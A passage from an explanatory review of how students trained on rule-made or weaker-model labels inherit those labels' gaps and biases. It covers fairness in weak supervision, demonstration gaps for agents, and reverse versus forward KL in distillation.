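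BioBERT improved on the rules much more when they covered very little. With rules built only from the examples in the instructions for human labelers, it scored 8.0 to 34.7 F1 points above a majority vote of the rules. With larger sets of rules, its lead was only 1.3 to 8.2 points. A short list leaves out many terms that resemble ones it contains, and a pretrained student can fill those gaps. The errors that remain after adding thousands of terms are probably harder to correct. Part of BioBERT's lead came from combining the rules with a better method than majority vote.

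Even when a student copies errors, training on imperfect labels can prepare it to learn from better ones. Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train a simple classifier on a language model's internal features. The classifier was right 72% of the time with the original model and 78% after they fine-tuned the model on a weaker model's labels. Fine-tuning the model on correct labels instead gave 82%. This could help explain why CheXbert improved so much with a small set of expert labels after training on the CheXpert labeler's outputs.

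### Rules that work better for some groups

A tool can have a low average error rate and still have a large blind spot for one group of people. *Mitigating Source Bias for Fairer Weak Supervision* (Shin, Cromp and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank that uses a credit score threshold to label loan applicants. The rule may work well for people with long credit histories but poorly for recent immigrants, who have had less time to build one.

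In their model, each rule j is most accurate at a particular point, its center. The strength of the connection between the rule's label and the correct answer for an input x is

θⱼ / (1 + d(centerⱼ, x))

where θⱼ is the rule's strength at its center and d is the distance from the center to x. As a group moves farther away, the rule's accuracy falls toward 50%, which is no better than guessing between two labels. In a test on census data, one rule was 90% to 100% accurate for one group and only 60% to 70% accurate for the other.

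Students trained on correct labels were compared with students trained on rule-made ones. The parity gap is the difference between two groups in the share of people who receive a positive prediction.

| Dataset | Training labels | Accuracy | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census data) | Correct | 82.4% | 0.216 |
| Adult (census data) | Rule-made | 71.7% | 0.475 |
| Bank Marketing | Correct | 91.2% | 0.128 |
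| Bank Marketing | Rule-made | 67.4% | 0.543 |

The size of the inherited bias depends on how we measure it. The rule-made labels more than doubled the parity gap on the census data and quadrupled it on the bank data. But the gap in the student's true positive rate hardly changed on the census data, at 0.331 with correct labels and 0.325 with rule-made ones.

Shin and colleagues reduced the bias by copying labels from neighbors. When a rule is less accurate for one group, their method gives each person in that group the label the rule gave a similar person in the other group. This works only if the two people really are comparable. The simplest version raised accuracy on the bank data to 87.6% and cut the parity gap to 0.106. It helped only slightly on the census data, where a more elaborate way of matching people made both accuracy and the parity gap much worse.

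### Gaps in demonstrations and facts that don't transfer

Coverage gaps also matter for agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. In *Inference-Time Distillation*, Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues (2025) put examples of a stronger model's work in a small language model's prompt, without training the small model on them. This raised the small model's success rate from 28% to 55% on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in apps such as email and calendars. The stronger model's success rate was 83%.

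The team examined 53 tasks that the teacher completed and the student failed, using a language model to judge the causes. It linked 48 of the failures to the examples, and in 33 of those the examples didn't show something the student needed, such as how to use a particular function. The researchers didn't report how often the examples had similar gaps in tasks the student completed. The missing step might also have been in the teacher's collected work but not among the few examples the system selected.

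The training objective can determine what a student learns even when the teacher has the right answer. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) gave neural teachers either new facts (random tables of digits, which a student could only memorize) or a new reasoning skill (combining known facts in branching calculations). The students wrote their own answers, and training compared the student's probabilities, p, with the teacher's, t, at each step using the reverse KL divergence, KL(p ‖ t).

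Across four models, students of the skilled teachers solved 79.1% of problems with new branching structures, but students of the teachers with new facts answered only 13.1% of direct questions about those facts. Reverse KL weights each difference by the student's own probability, so it barely penalizes a student for ignoring a correct answer that the student considers very unlikely. Switching to forward KL, which weights differences by the teacher's probability, raised accuracy on the new facts from 11% to 54% for one model and from 33% to 94% for another.

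Training on a rule-based tool's outputs normally uses forward KL because the tool gives only one answer, which makes reverse KL infinite for any student that gives another answer some probability. The student can't work out an arbitrary gap in the tool's word list from anything else it knows, so the gap resembles a random table more than a reasoning skill. If the results for neural teachers carry over, forward KL is well suited to passing on such quirks. Researchers could test this by adding a few arbitrary exceptions to a labeler's rules and measuring how many of them the student reproduces.
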